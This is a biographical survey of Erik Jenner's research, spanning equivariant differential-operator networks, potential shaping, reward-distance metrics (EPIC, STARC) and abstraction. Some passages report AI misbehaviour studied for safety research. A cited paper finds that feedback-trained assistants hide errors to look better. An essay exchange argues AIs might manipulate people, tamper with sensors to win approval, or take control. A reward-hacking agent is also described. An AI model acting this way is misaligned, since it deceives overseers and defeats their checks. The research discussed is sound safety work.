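# Erik Jenner: from equivariant neural networks to AI safety research at Berkeley and Google DeepMind

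## Physics, Amsterdam and equivariant networks, to 2022

Erik Jenner is a machine learning researcher who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind. He studied physics as an undergraduate at the University of Heidelberg, then took a master's degree in artificial intelligence at the University of Amsterdam. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, included him in its class of 2022, and its profile *Erik Jenner* describes him as an incoming doctoral student of Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. By then he had worked on reward functions with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He joined Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team in February 2025, according to the page *Erik Jenner* at MATS, a programme through which he has mentored newer researchers.

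Jenner's earliest papers had little to do with AI safety. His page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists two from 2021. He wrote one with Enrique Fita Sanmartín and Fred Hamprecht, about extensions of Karger's algorithm, a randomised method for cutting a graph in two through as few edges as possible. He wrote the other, *Steerable Partial Differential Operators for Equivariant Neural Networks*, with Maurice Weiler of the University of Amsterdam, and it appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022. Jenner did that work as an intern at the QUVA Lab, a joint lab of Qualcomm and the university.

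### Equivariance

Suppose that one layer of a neural network takes in a photograph and puts out a map of the edges in it. Turn the photograph by 30 degrees, apply the layer, and compare the result with what comes from applying the layer first and turning the edge map by 30 degrees afterwards. If the two always agree, for every photograph and every angle, the layer is equivariant under rotation. A network of such layers does not have to learn separately what a cup looks like upright and what it looks like on its side. (The final label, "cup", should not change at all under rotation. That special case goes by the name of invariance.)

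An edge map has one number at each point, so rotating it only moves the numbers. A wind map has an arrow at each point, so rotating it should also turn the arrows. If the map is rotated a quarter-turn anticlockwise, an arrow that lies east of the centre and points east should end up north of the centre and point north. If the arrow moved without turning, the rotated map would show a different wind.

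Mathematicians call the first kind of map a scalar field and the second a vector field. When a rotation g and then a shift t act on either kind of field f, the new value at the point x is ρ(g) f(g⁻¹(x − t)). Here g⁻¹(x − t) is the point that moves to x, and the matrix ρ(g), given by the representation ρ, transforms the field's value at that point. This matrix is 1 for a scalar field and g itself for a vector field. Other representations describe features with more components. A layer Φ is equivariant if Φ(h ▷ f) = h ▷ Φ(f) for every transformation h in the chosen group, where h ▷ f is the transformed field.

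Most image networks are equivariant under shifts because they use convolutions, which slide one small grid of weights, the kernel, over the whole image. Weiler and others had extended this equivariance to rotations and reflections with steerable convolutional networks, whose kernels satisfy an extra symmetry condition.

Physicists also describe the world with fields and equivariant maps between them, and the symmetries are largely the same, but their maps are usually differential operators. The gradient turns a temperature field into arrows that point towards warmer places. The divergence measures how strongly a flow spreads out from each point, and the two-dimensional curl measures how strongly it swirls. Jenner and Weiler wanted to know which differential operators are equivariant, for any type of field and any symmetry group, so that they could use them as network layers. They hoped this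 would complete the analogy with physics and let more ideas pass between the two subjects. Zhengyang Shen and colleagues had built equivariant networks out of differential operators a year earlier, but their construction, PDO-eConvs, left out the gradient, the divergence and the other operators that physicists use most.

### Two conditions

A partial differential operator, or PDO, is a weighted sum of partial derivatives, such as 3∂₁ + ∂₁∂₂. Here ∂₁ and ∂₂ give a field's rates of change along the first and second axes. The weights may vary from point to point. If the fields have several components, the operator is a matrix of such sums, with a row for each output component and a column for each input component. For vector fields in the plane, the divergence operator is the one-row matrix (∂₁ ∂₂).

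A partial differential operator (PDO) is equivariant under translations if and only if all its coefficients are constant. If the coefficients grew towards the right edge of an image, the operator would respond more strongly to the same pattern there. Keeping them constant is like applying the same kernel at every position in a convolution.

For rotations and other linear transformations, Jenner and Weiler turned the operator into a polynomial by writing x₁ in place of ∂₁ and x₂ in place of ∂₂. The Laplacian, Δ = ∂₁² + ∂₂², becomes x₁² + x₂², the squared distance from the origin. The translation works in both directions. Adding operators corresponds to adding polynomials, and applying one operator after another corresponds to multiplying them. Let P be the matrix of polynomials that belongs to an operator with constant coefficients. They proved that the operator is equivariant under a group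 G if and only if

P((g⁻¹)ᵀx) = ρ_out(g) P(x) ρ_in(g)⁻¹

for every g in G and every point x. Here ρ_in and ρ_out are the representations of the input and output fields. The inverse transpose on the left reflects the fact that derivatives transform the opposite way from positions: stretch an image to twice its width, and the slopes across it halve. For rotations and reflections the inverse transpose of g is just g, and the left side becomes P(gx).

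Rotations of the plane illustrate the condition. Between two scalar fields, both representations equal 1, so the condition becomes p(gx) = p(x). The polynomial must be constant on every circle about the origin, so it depends only on x₁² + x₂². The corresponding equivariant operators are the polynomials in the Laplacian, such as 2Δ² + Δ + 3. The operator ∂₁ alone is not equivariant, because it measures change along one particular axis. This much was already known. Ballerin and Grong (2026), in *Equivariant nonlinear partial differential operators on constant curvature spaces*, credit Sigurdur Helgason with proving it in 1959 for a wider class of spaces.

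Network layers also need maps between fields of other types. From a vector field to a scalar field, P is a row of two polynomials and the condition becomes P(gx) = P(x)g⁻¹. Once P is known at one point of a circle, rotation fixes it at every other point of that circle. That leaves two free numbers per circle, one for the part of P that points outwards and one for the part that points along the circle. The outward part gives the divergence and the other part gives the curl. Since everything must remain polynomial, the equivariant operators are those of the form

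q₁(Δ) div + q₂(Δ) curl,

where q₁ and q₂ are any polynomials in one variable. A computer can only handle operators of limited order. If one allows derivatives up to the third, what remains is

c₁ Δ div + c₂ div + c₃ Δ curl + c₄ curl.

The network learns the four numbers c₁ to c₄, and the layer is equivariant for any values of them. An unrestricted operator of the same order with constant coefficients would have twenty such numbers. Requiring reflection symmetry as well removes the two curl terms, because a reflection reverses the direction of a swirl.

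In simple cases like these, the resulting operators were all combinations of familiar ones, which Jenner and Weiler took as a sign that equivariance was the right notion. For more complicated features, they could build on existing solutions, because under rotations and reflections the condition on P is identical to the condition on steerable kernels, which researchers had already solved for many groups. Those solutions are products of an angular part and an arbitrary function of distance. Jenner and Weiler showed that the angular part always extends to a polynomial, then replaced the arbitrary function with powers of the squared distance, which become powers of the Laplacian. This gave them complete lists of building blocks for all compact groups of rotations and reflections in the plane, and for the full rotation group in three dimensions, with or without reflections.

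### Convolutions and derivatives as one thing

The theory of Schwartz distributions explains more deeply why the two conditions nearly match. A distribution is a continuous linear rule that assigns a number to every smooth test function. An ordinary function defines a distribution by assigning to each test function the integral of their product. Other distributions don't come from ordinary functions. For example, the Dirac delta gives the test function's value at a single point, and the derivatives of the delta give the test function's derivatives there, up to a sign.

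Convolving an image with an ordinary function gives a weighted average over a neighbourhood, which is what a convolutional layer computes. Convolving it with a derivative of the Dirac delta gives the derivative of the image. Ordinary functions and derivatives of the delta are both distributions, and Jenner and Weiler proved that every continuous, linear, translation-equivariant map between smooth fields that vanish outside a bounded region is a convolution with some distribution. These maps include the gradient and the Laplacian, which are not convolutions with ordinary kernels. Machine learning researchers often state that all translation-equivariant linear maps are convolutions with ordinary kernels, which holds only if one assumes from the start that the map is an integral against an ordinary function.

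The same framework explains the inverse transpose. One can read the polynomial P as the Fourier transform of a kernel, and the Fourier transform commutes with rotations and reflections but not with stretching. So the two conditions coincide for groups of rotations and reflections, which matter most in practice, and differ for other groups.

### Experiments

Applying a PDO to pixels requires approximating it with a stencil, a small grid of weights much like a kernel. Jenner and Weiler compared three ways to do this. Finite differences estimate a slope from the differences between neighbouring pixels. A variant based on radial basis functions (RBF) also works on scattered points. The third method uses the derivatives of a Gaussian bell curve, which also blurs the image slightly.

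Jenner and Weiler's main benchmark was rotated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits turned by various angles, with 12,000 training images and 50,000 test images. The networks with 5×5 stencils had six layers equivariant under sixteen rotations, followed by two ordinary layers. Those with 3×3 stencils had eight equivariant layers, to compensate for the smaller area each layer covers. They also tested on STL-10, a set of natural photographs, using only its 5,000 labelled training images. The first two blocks of the STL-10 network were equivariant under four rotations and reflections, and the last under reflections only. The table gives test errors in per cent, averaged over six runs.

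| Network | Rotated MNIST, 3×3 | Rotated MNIST, 5×5 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 2.00 | 1.96 | 12.7 |
| Steerable kernels | 0.74 | 0.68 | 10.2 |
| Steerable PDOs, Gaussian | 0.80 | 0.75 | 10.6 |
| Steerable PDOs, finite differences | 1.20 | 1.54 | 12.1 |
| Steerable PDOs, RBF | 1.31 | 1.48 | 14.3 |

Equivariance cut the error on rotated digits by more than half in the best cases, even though the ordinary network also trained on randomly rotated copies. The gap between steerable kernels and Gaussian PDOs on the digits is small, but at 5×5 it is about three times the spread between runs, so it is probably real. On STL-10, the gap is smaller than the spread. The PDO networks there had 3.2 million parameters, compared with 4.2 million for the steerable kernels and 11 million for the ordinary network.

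The third task was to predict the velocity and pressure of a fluid flowing smoothly around different objects. Velocity is a vector field, so the predicted vectors have to rotate with the scene, which the earlier PDO-eConvs could not represent. Equivariance under eight rotations lowered the mean squared error from 3.20 to 2.26 with kernels and from 2.75 to 2.32 with PDOs. The difference between the two equivariant networks is within the error margins.

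The operators did not quite match the kernels because a derivative depends only on the immediate surroundings of a point. When Jenner and Weiler approximated one on a 5×5 stencil, the outermost weights were tiny, and even on a 3×3 stencil the corners tended towards zero, which wasted much of the stencil. Finite differences therefore did worse with the larger stencil, because the network gained almost no extra field of view and had two fewer layers. The blur in the Gaussian method spreads the weights outwards, which recovers most of the loss.

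Equivariance is exact only in the continuous theory. On a square pixel grid, it fails slightly for rotations that are not multiples of 90 degrees. Finite differences have a theoretical bound on this error, but in the experiments, kernels and all three kinds of PDO had similar equivariance errors.

### Uses

These results give little reason to swap kernels for PDOs in an ordinary image network, and Jenner and Weiler acknowledged that locality can be a disadvantage. They expected the operators to be useful where locality is desirable or where a method needs derivatives anyway. Their example was *Probabilistic Numeric Convolutional Neural Networks* (Finzi, Bondesan and Welling, 2020), which processes continuous signals with layers whose features evolve under a differential equation. Such a layer is equivariant exactly when its differential operator is. Finzi and colleagues had derived a condition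 for this, a special case of the one above, but had not built or tested the equivariant version. Jenner and Weiler's lists provided the operators it needed. Jenner and Weiler also had curved spaces in mind. Convolutions on these spaces require a way of measuring distances. PDOs can work without one and can be equivariant under any smooth deformation of the space, as is common in physics.

Their code became part of E2CNN, Weiler and Gabriele Cesa's software library for steerable networks, so users can mix kernels and PDOs in one network. *Equivariant non-linear maps for neural networks on homogeneous spaces* (Nyholm, Carlsson and colleagues, 2025) cites the paper as a precedent for working with smooth fields of bounded extent, a setting in which kernels are naturally distributions. It also covers non-linear layers, including the attention mechanism of transformers, which the linear theory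 of 2021 did not. Weiler is one of its four authors.

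## Reward functions and the work with Adam Gleave, 2021 to 2024

In 2021 Jenner, then at the University of Amsterdam, became an intern at CHAI. *CHAI Welcomes New Collaborators and Interns* (CHAI, 2021) lists him as one of sixteen newcomers whom its graduate students would mentor online. He worked with Adam Gleave, whose curriculum vitae lists him among past students. Joar Skalse, from Oxford, joined in the same group, also to work with Gleave. Gleave was a doctoral student of Stuart Russell from 2017 to 2022, and spent part of 2019 at DeepMind, where he worked with Jan Leike on a way to evaluate reward models. In January 2022 he became chief executive of FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit he co-founded.

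All three addressed the same practical problem. A programmer can write down what counts as winning at chess, but not what counts as driving considerately. For tasks like considerate driving, researchers often train a model of what people want, using demonstrations or people's choices between pairs of behaviours, and then train an agent to score well according to that model. If the model is wrong, the agent learns to do the wrong thing, so it would be useful to find the model's errors before training the agent.

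### Potential shaping

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, dynamics (the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another), and a reward function. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to the step from state s to state s′ by action a. A policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. The return of a path is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Regret is the true reward lost by optimising an incorrect reward function.

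Two reward functions can differ in almost every number and still have the same optimal policies, as when one is double the other. Ng, Harada and Russell described a less obvious case, potential shaping, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step, where Φ can be any function that gives a number, the potential, to each state.

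Programmers add such terms as hints because an agent rewarded only at the goal may take very long to reach it by chance, but careless hints backfire. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) recount a case from 1998 in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards its goal, and learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus forever.

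Potential shaping avoids this. Suppose γ = 0.9 and states A, B and C have potentials 0, 2 and 5. An agent can go from A to C through B, or wait one step at A and then go directly to C. The table shows how much the shaping term adds to the return.

| Path | First step | Second step, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B→C | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 0.9 × (0.9 × 5 − 2) = 2.25 | 4.05 |
| A→A→C | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.9 × (0.9 × 5 − 0) = 4.05 | 4.05 |

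Passing through B adds 1.8 on arrival and subtracts 1.8 on departure, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain: γ²Φ(C) − Φ(A) = 0.81 × 5 − 0. On a path of T steps, the final potential is multiplied by γᵀ, so if the potentials are bounded, this term approaches zero as the path gets longer. That leaves −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent has no influence over where it starts, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

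### Simplifying a reward function before looking at it

This freedom is convenient for programmers, but it makes learned reward functions harder to inspect because a complicated potential can obscure a simple goal. In 2020 Gleave mentored another intern, Eric Michaud, on the interpretability of reward models (CHAI, *Summer 2020 Interns*, 2020). Michaud, Gleave and Russell tried general-purpose tools such as saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output. These gave some insight, but they concluded that reward functions might need their own interpretability methods.

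Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, proposed to exploit the nuisance. If many reward functions are equivalent to the learned one, r, one can search among them for the simplest and look at that:

r′ = arg min J(r̂), over all r̂ equivalent to r.

Here J is a cost that is low for simple functions. Jenner and Gleave treated two reward functions as equivalent if they differed by potential shaping, so they only had to find a good potential, which they did by gradient descent. They tried one cost that favours sparse rewards, which are close to zero on most steps, and another that favours smooth rewards, which change little from one step to the next. The method needs only the reward model's outputs, so it works however the model was trained.

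Jenner and Gleave first tested the search on 10 × 10 gridworlds, toy environments in which an agent moves between squares on a board. In one, the true reward was 1 at a goal square in the corner and 0 elsewhere. In another, it favoured a diagonal path to the goal. They disguised both rewards with hand-made shaping, based on the distance to the goal or on random potentials. The search recovered a reward close to the original each time.

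They then trained reward models on artificial data, either demonstrations by an expert policy or choices between pairs of paths. In the gridworlds, these models remained hard to interpret. After preprocessing, the goal tended to stand out a little more in the model trained on choices, but the result was still very noisy. The model trained on demonstrations was even further from the true reward.

The method helped more in mountain car, a standard control task with continuous positions and speeds. For one of the two models, Jenner and Gleave shaped the true reward before generating the artificial choices, to imitate people who give credit for partial progress. Preprocessing simplified both reward curves, especially the shaped one, though some noise remained.

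Jenner and Gleave inferred that the leftover noise probably showed actual errors in the learned models. If a model had learned a shaped version of the true reward, the search should have removed the shaping, as it did with the hand-made examples. As a control, they applied the search to shaped versions of the true mountain car reward, and it returned clean curves. This makes their inference persuasive because it rules out the simplest alternative, that the search does not work on mountain car at all.

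Allowing more kinds of transformation might have removed more noise, but some transformations preserve the optimal policy in one environment and not in others, so the simplified reward could mislead anyone who wanted to use it elsewhere. Even potential shaping, which always preserves the optimal policy, can make that policy easier or harder to find, so a training run may end differently with the simplified reward than with the original.

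### Shaping as a gradient

The word "potential" comes from physics. The work needed to carry a stone up a hill against gravity depends on the heights at the two ends and not on the route, and physicists call such a force conservative. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, turned this resemblance into a theory. (Herke van Hoof is a researcher at the University of Amsterdam.) They drew an MDP as a graph, with states as nodes and possible transitions as arrows, and defined the gradient of a potential as

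(grad Φ)(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is the potential shaping term. When γ = 1, it is the ordinary gradient on a graph, the difference between the values at the two ends of an arrow. The return of a path corresponds to a line integral, which in physics adds up a force along a route.

They called a reward function conservative if all infinite paths from the same starting state have the same return. Their central equivalence is that, for bounded rewards and γ below 1, a reward function is conservative exactly when it is the gradient of a bounded potential. The cancellation in the table shows that such a gradient is conservative. Conversely, let R be conservative and let G(s) be the return that all paths from s share. A path that begins with a step from s to s′ yields R(s, a, s′) on that step and γG(s′) afterwards, so G(s) = R(s, a, s′) + γG(s′). Setting Φ = −G and rearranging gives R(s,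 a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The framework also has a curl, which is the difference in return between two-step routes with the same start and end, such as A→B→C and A→A→C. For potential shaping, the curl is always zero. The converse holds if any two steps out of the same state can be followed by steps that meet again, so in that case a reward function is conservative if its curl is zero for every such pair of routes.

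The main use of the theory was to strengthen the 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues. They had proved that, if one knows nothing about the dynamics, potential shaping is the only term one can add to every reward function without ever changing the optimal policies. This is a strong condition because it allows for environments in which the agent can jump from any state to any other. Someone designing a reward for a robot in a maze may not know where the walls are, but does know that the robot cannot teleport. The 1999 theorem left open whether, given such knowledge, other terms could also be added without changing the optimal policies.

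Jenner and colleagues proved that it usually doesn't. Their version excludes transitions known to be impossible and requires only that the remaining graph have distinguishing actions: whenever a state s has arrows to two different states s′ and s″, one action can lead to s′ and a different action can lead to s″. At least one environment that fits the graph then lets the agent choose between s′ and s″. Under this condition, an added term preserves the optimal policies in all environments that fit the graph if and only if it is conservative, and hence a bounded potential shaping.

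The claim would fail without some such condition. An agent with only one action has only one policy, which stays optimal whatever is added to the reward. Distinguishing actions exclude cases like this, where a bonus is harmless only because the agent can do nothing to obtain it.

The last part of the paper is about choosing one representative from each family of equivalent rewards. Jenner and his co-authors defined a divergence, roughly the reward on the arrows leaving a state minus the discounted reward on those entering it, and proved that each family contains exactly one reward function whose divergence is zero everywhere. This function also has the smallest sum of squared values in its family. The paper uses discrete forms of gradient, curl and divergence, operators that Jenner had been building into image networks the year before.

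### The EPIC distance

A representative of this kind helps measure how far apart two reward functions are. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because equivalent functions may differ in every entry. The usual alternative was to train an agent on the learned reward and watch its behavior, which can give false reassurance. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, so the learned reward seems correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

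Their answer was EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first replaces each reward function with a canonical form,

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over an action A and states S and S′ drawn independently at random. The extra terms cancel any shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a chosen spread of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret between the two optimal policies is at most a constant times this distance, provided that the chosen transitions cover those the policies make.

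The random draws deliberately ignore the dynamics, since an agent may have to work in an environment that nobody has seen yet. But often no step is possible between two randomly drawn states, and a learned reward model has had no training on such steps. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, objected that EPIC therefore relies on inaccurate values. Their distance, DARD, draws successor states from the environment's dynamics. *Calculus on MDPs* also criticized DARD, because it still uses some impossible transitions and its canonical form may not be equivalent to the original reward.

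Later in 2022, Jenner, Skalse and Gleave published a workshop paper, *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances*. They described EPIC (Gleave's own metric) and DARD as ad hoc and liable to "serious pathologies in some settings", and proposed a general class of distances that includes EPIC as a special case.

### STARC

The full version of this work appeared at ICLR in 2024 under Skalse's lead, with Jenner and Gleave among the co-authors. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, defined a family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison metrics, by a recipe with three steps: canonicalise, normalise, measure. In symbols,

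d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)), with s(R) = c(R)/n(c(R)).

The function c picks the canonical form, n measures its size so that scale drops out, and m is an ordinary measure of distance. (If c(R) is zero everywhere, it stays as it is.)

The canonical form has to remove more than potential shaping. Suppose that an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 10 for the first and 0 for the second is worth the same, on average, as 5 for either. STARC treats such rewards as equal, which EPIC does not. One suitable choice of c is

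c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ follows the environment's dynamics and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. Shaping a reward by Φ lowers V by exactly Φ, so the two changes cancel, and averaging over S′ removes the difference between the gamble and the sure 5.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. The main theorems concern what happens when it isn't. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under R₁, the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under R₂. Suppose that someone moves from a policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that R₂ rates at least as highly. The loss, as a share of everything at stake, is

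(J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂)) / (max J₁ − min J₁).

Let W be the largest possible value of this share, assuming that R₁ does not rate all policies equally. Then

L · d(R₁, R₂) ≤ W ≤ U · d(R₁, R₂),

where L and U are positive constants that do not depend on the two reward functions. The upper bound means that a small distance guarantees a small loss. By the lower bound, a large distance always corresponds to some pair of policies for which the loss is large. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors, which is why Skalse and colleagues called their answer essentially complete. Constant factors can be large, however, and the theorems don't identify the best member of the family.

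EPIC has neither bound in this form. Its guarantee limits the loss relative to the overall size of the rewards in R₁, not the difference between the best and worst policies. If R₁ contains huge values for transitions that never occur, the guarantee can allow a loss as large as that entire difference. EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies identically in every environment.

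Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, and that no distance could give one for arbitrary environments. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same reward and regret is zero, however much the reward functions differ. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment, so its distance, unlike EPIC's, depends on the dynamics.

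Skalse and his co-authors did not regard this as a serious limitation, since one can estimate the distance without knowing the probabilities, using transitions sampled from the environment where the agent will eventually work. That reply is convincing if this environment is available for testing, but otherwise the guarantee covers only the environment used in the test. STARC would detect the mistaken ranking of B and C in the earlier example as long as the agent can reach both during testing, but it would not detect a disagreement about states that the agent can reach only after deployment.

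In the main experiment, they compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions, checking how well each distance tracked the regret between optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. A STARC metric with the canonical form above reached 0.856 with the same kind of norm as the other two, and 0.873 with a different one. This canonical form beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations of normalisation and distance measure, though EPIC already tracked regret fairly well in these small environments.

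Results were less encouraging on Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous movements. The STARC estimates ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order of distance from the true one. But the estimate for a shaped version of the true reward was about 0.9, although the exact distance is 0, probably because the calculation turns all sampling noise into positive distance. Estimates like these can rank reward models, but they are too inflated to use in the regret bounds. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when data cover few of the possible transitions.

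### Software and human feedback

Jenner also contributed to *imitation*, a software library that Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) presented as a reliable baseline for research. It included seven algorithms for learning from demonstrations or preferences, and automated tests covered 98% of its code. Jenner wrote its first implementation of preference comparison, which infers a reward function from choices between fragments of behaviour.

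He also co-authored *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024), which studies feedback from people who see only part of what an AI does. For example, a user may prefer one failed software installation to another because the assistant has hidden the error message. Jenner and his co-authors proved that if a given state always looks the same to the observer, a policy that is optimal according to such feedback but not actually optimal must make its results look better than they are, sacrifice real performance to make a good impression, or both.

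## The Berkeley PhD and the search for a theory of abstraction, 2022 to 2024

After Amsterdam, Jenner became a doctoral student of Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Russell co-authored a standard AI textbook and the 1999 theorem on potential shaping that Jenner had helped to strengthen. He also founded CHAI, whose researchers study how to build AI systems that benefit people even though nobody can write down exactly what people want.

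Jenner held fellowships from the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. He said he aimed to find principled ways to align AI with human values that would still work for very powerful future systems. His earlier papers had dealt with the reward functions used to train an agent, but at Berkeley he began to study what happens inside the trained network.

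### The reply to Katja Grace

Early in this period, Jenner set out his reasons for worrying about such systems. In August 2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of holes in the usual argument for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. As Grace (2022) reconstructed it, the argument is that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be bad, and that the future will then probably be bad too. She raised doubts about every step. Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied that October in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They defended the claim that, without big advances in alignment, continued AI development would probably end in an existential catastrophe, though they didn't try to predict when.

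Grace had suggested that AI systems could be useful without pursuing goals very single-mindedly. Jenner and Treutlein thought this depended on the difficulty of the task. A system can drive a car across town using familiar methods. But a system that reliably does something humanity has failed to do, such as preventing every disease, must use a method nobody has found, and many such methods involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. They expected people to keep giving AI harder tasks, partly because of competition. For example, an election becomes harder to win once the other side has a powerful AI to place its advertisements.

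Grace had also argued that an AI whose values differ slightly from ours might do little harm, since people's values also differ from one another's. They partly agreed. If a proxy for the true utility is never wrong by more than ε, choosing the outcome it rates highest loses at most 2ε of true utility, because the proxy may rate that outcome ε too high and the best one ε too low. They were worried instead about a proxy that is nearly perfect in ordinary situations and completely wrong in a few others. For example, an AI trained on human approval might learn to tamper with the sensors people use to check its work, because the results then look excellent.

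Grace also argued that because image generators produce convincing faces, even though a small mistake is enough to ruin a face, AI might learn human values just as precisely. Jenner and Treutlein replied that a generator imitates existing examples, and there are none of superhuman performance. One could instead search for whatever a learned model scores highest, but the image that a face detector rates most face-like doesn't look like a face.

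Jenner and Treutlein answered doubts that a superhuman system could overpower humanity by arguing that people would keep building more capable systems until one could. They thought that corporations, which also outperform individuals, have not taken over the world because they have a limited number of people and coordinate poorly, and that AI need not share those limits.

They conceded people would not build a system they knew would lead to disaster. Their case therefore depended on failures that nobody notices in time, or on alignment methods that work for years and then suddenly fail. They thought it quite likely that trial and error would stop working too soon, but listed this among the points where a sceptic might reasonably want better arguments. They also believed that an AI able to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI would be dangerous itself by default, but admitted they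 had only "fuzzy intuitions" for this.

A reader then objected that an AI might do better by working within a market economy than by seizing power, provided that AI systems did not collude. One of the two agreed that the reply had not dealt with this well and suggested a slower route to the same end, in which people might still own the economy on paper but find it harder and harder to get what they want from it. This argument differs from the one in the post and needs different evidence. The exchange took place before the release of ChatGPT, so it shows what Jenner thought in late 2022, not necessarily what he thinks now.

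### Abstractions of computations

In February 2023 Jenner published *Research agenda: Formalizing abstractions of computations*, a plan for studying how an AI produces its outputs, since those outputs can look good while something is wrong. A neural network is hard to understand partly because its weights are an unfamiliar format and partly because it is huge. Jenner concentrated on the size. Programmers learning how the Linux kernel works start with the main modules and how they interact, and ignore the rest until they need it, rather than reading the source code from top to bottom. Jenner wanted a mathematical definition of this kind of simplification, general enough to cover every way of simplifying a computation, and a way to identify the useful ones.

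He described a computation as a set of memory states and a function τ that takes each state to the next. An abstraction is a function f that replaces each full state m with a summary f(m), usually discarding information. To count as an abstraction of the computation and not just of its data, it needs a matching step τ′ that works on summaries alone:

f(τ(m)) = τ′(f(m)) for every state m.

Running one step and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and running the simplified step. (Equivariance has the same form, with a rotation in place of the computational step.)

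In a program that adds up a list of whole numbers, the state consists of the running total and the numbers still to come, for example a total of 12 with 7 and 4 remaining. If the summary records only whether each of these is odd or even, it is enough to work out that the next total, 19, is odd, because even plus odd is odd. If the summary instead records only whether each number is greater than 10, no rule τ′ exists. Adding 3 to 6 gives 9 and adding 7 to 6 gives 13, so two states with the same summary lead to states with different summaries.

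One of Jenner's examples compares two circuits that always give the same output. The first computes the logical AND of its inputs with a tree of AND gates. The AND of all the values this circuit still has to use never changes, because each gate replaces two values with their AND. The second circuit uses NOT and OR gates instead. With inputs 1 and 1, the AND of its remaining values starts at 1, drops to 0 after the first NOT gate, and returns to 1 at the end. An abstraction that treats this value as constant therefore fits any tree of AND gates but not the second circuit, which is a difference in mechanism that no test of the outputs could reveal.

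The condition alone is too weak, because the full computation satisfies it as an abstraction of itself, and so does a summary with only one possible value, which contains no information. Jenner proposed looking for the smallest abstraction that still predicts the aspects of the output one cares about, and acknowledged that this wording glossed over much of the difficulty.

He hoped that a good definition would make it possible to search for abstractions automatically. If people could understand the results, this would automate interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally. Even if they couldn't, a program might still use the results to check a network or to notice when it starts to work differently. People ultimately want good behaviour, but Jenner guessed that the most practical way to approximate a complicated system's behaviour reliably across many inputs is to approximate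 its internal structure. A simpler model that only imitates the outputs is easy to train but may diverge from the original on unfamiliar inputs. The case for the agenda depends heavily on this guess, and he had no strong argument for it beyond its plausibility and some examples.

The framework also could not yet merge several steps of a program into one, and it required exact agreement, whereas most useful abstractions are leaky. One commenter thought that leakiness was the real subject and that a theory of exact abstractions would probably miss 90% of the work. Jenner agreed that practically every abstraction of a real network would leak, but he thought the exact case was a reasonable place to start because problems such as finding abstractions efficiently arise there too. He also worried that the concept might be too messy for any neat theory, or that a successful theory would only confirm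 that interpretability researchers should carry on with what they were doing.

### Reviewing natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, had been working on abstraction for several years, mostly with examples from the physical world. He describes an abstraction as a summary of the information in one part of the world that is relevant "far away". A mouse fleeing a cat has to track the cat's position and direction, but it can ignore the movement of each hair, because noise soon drowns out any effect a hair might have on the mouse. Since most creatures and machines have to predict similar things, Wentworth expected them to arrive at similar summaries.

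His ideas were spread over many informal posts. In March 2023 Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan collected them in *Natural Abstractions*, which also turned two of the proof sketches into formal proofs and criticised the programme. Jenner wrote most of the text and divided the hypothesis into nine smaller claims. He later explained that many newcomers to AI safety were excited about this research, and that some were too optimistic about its progress.

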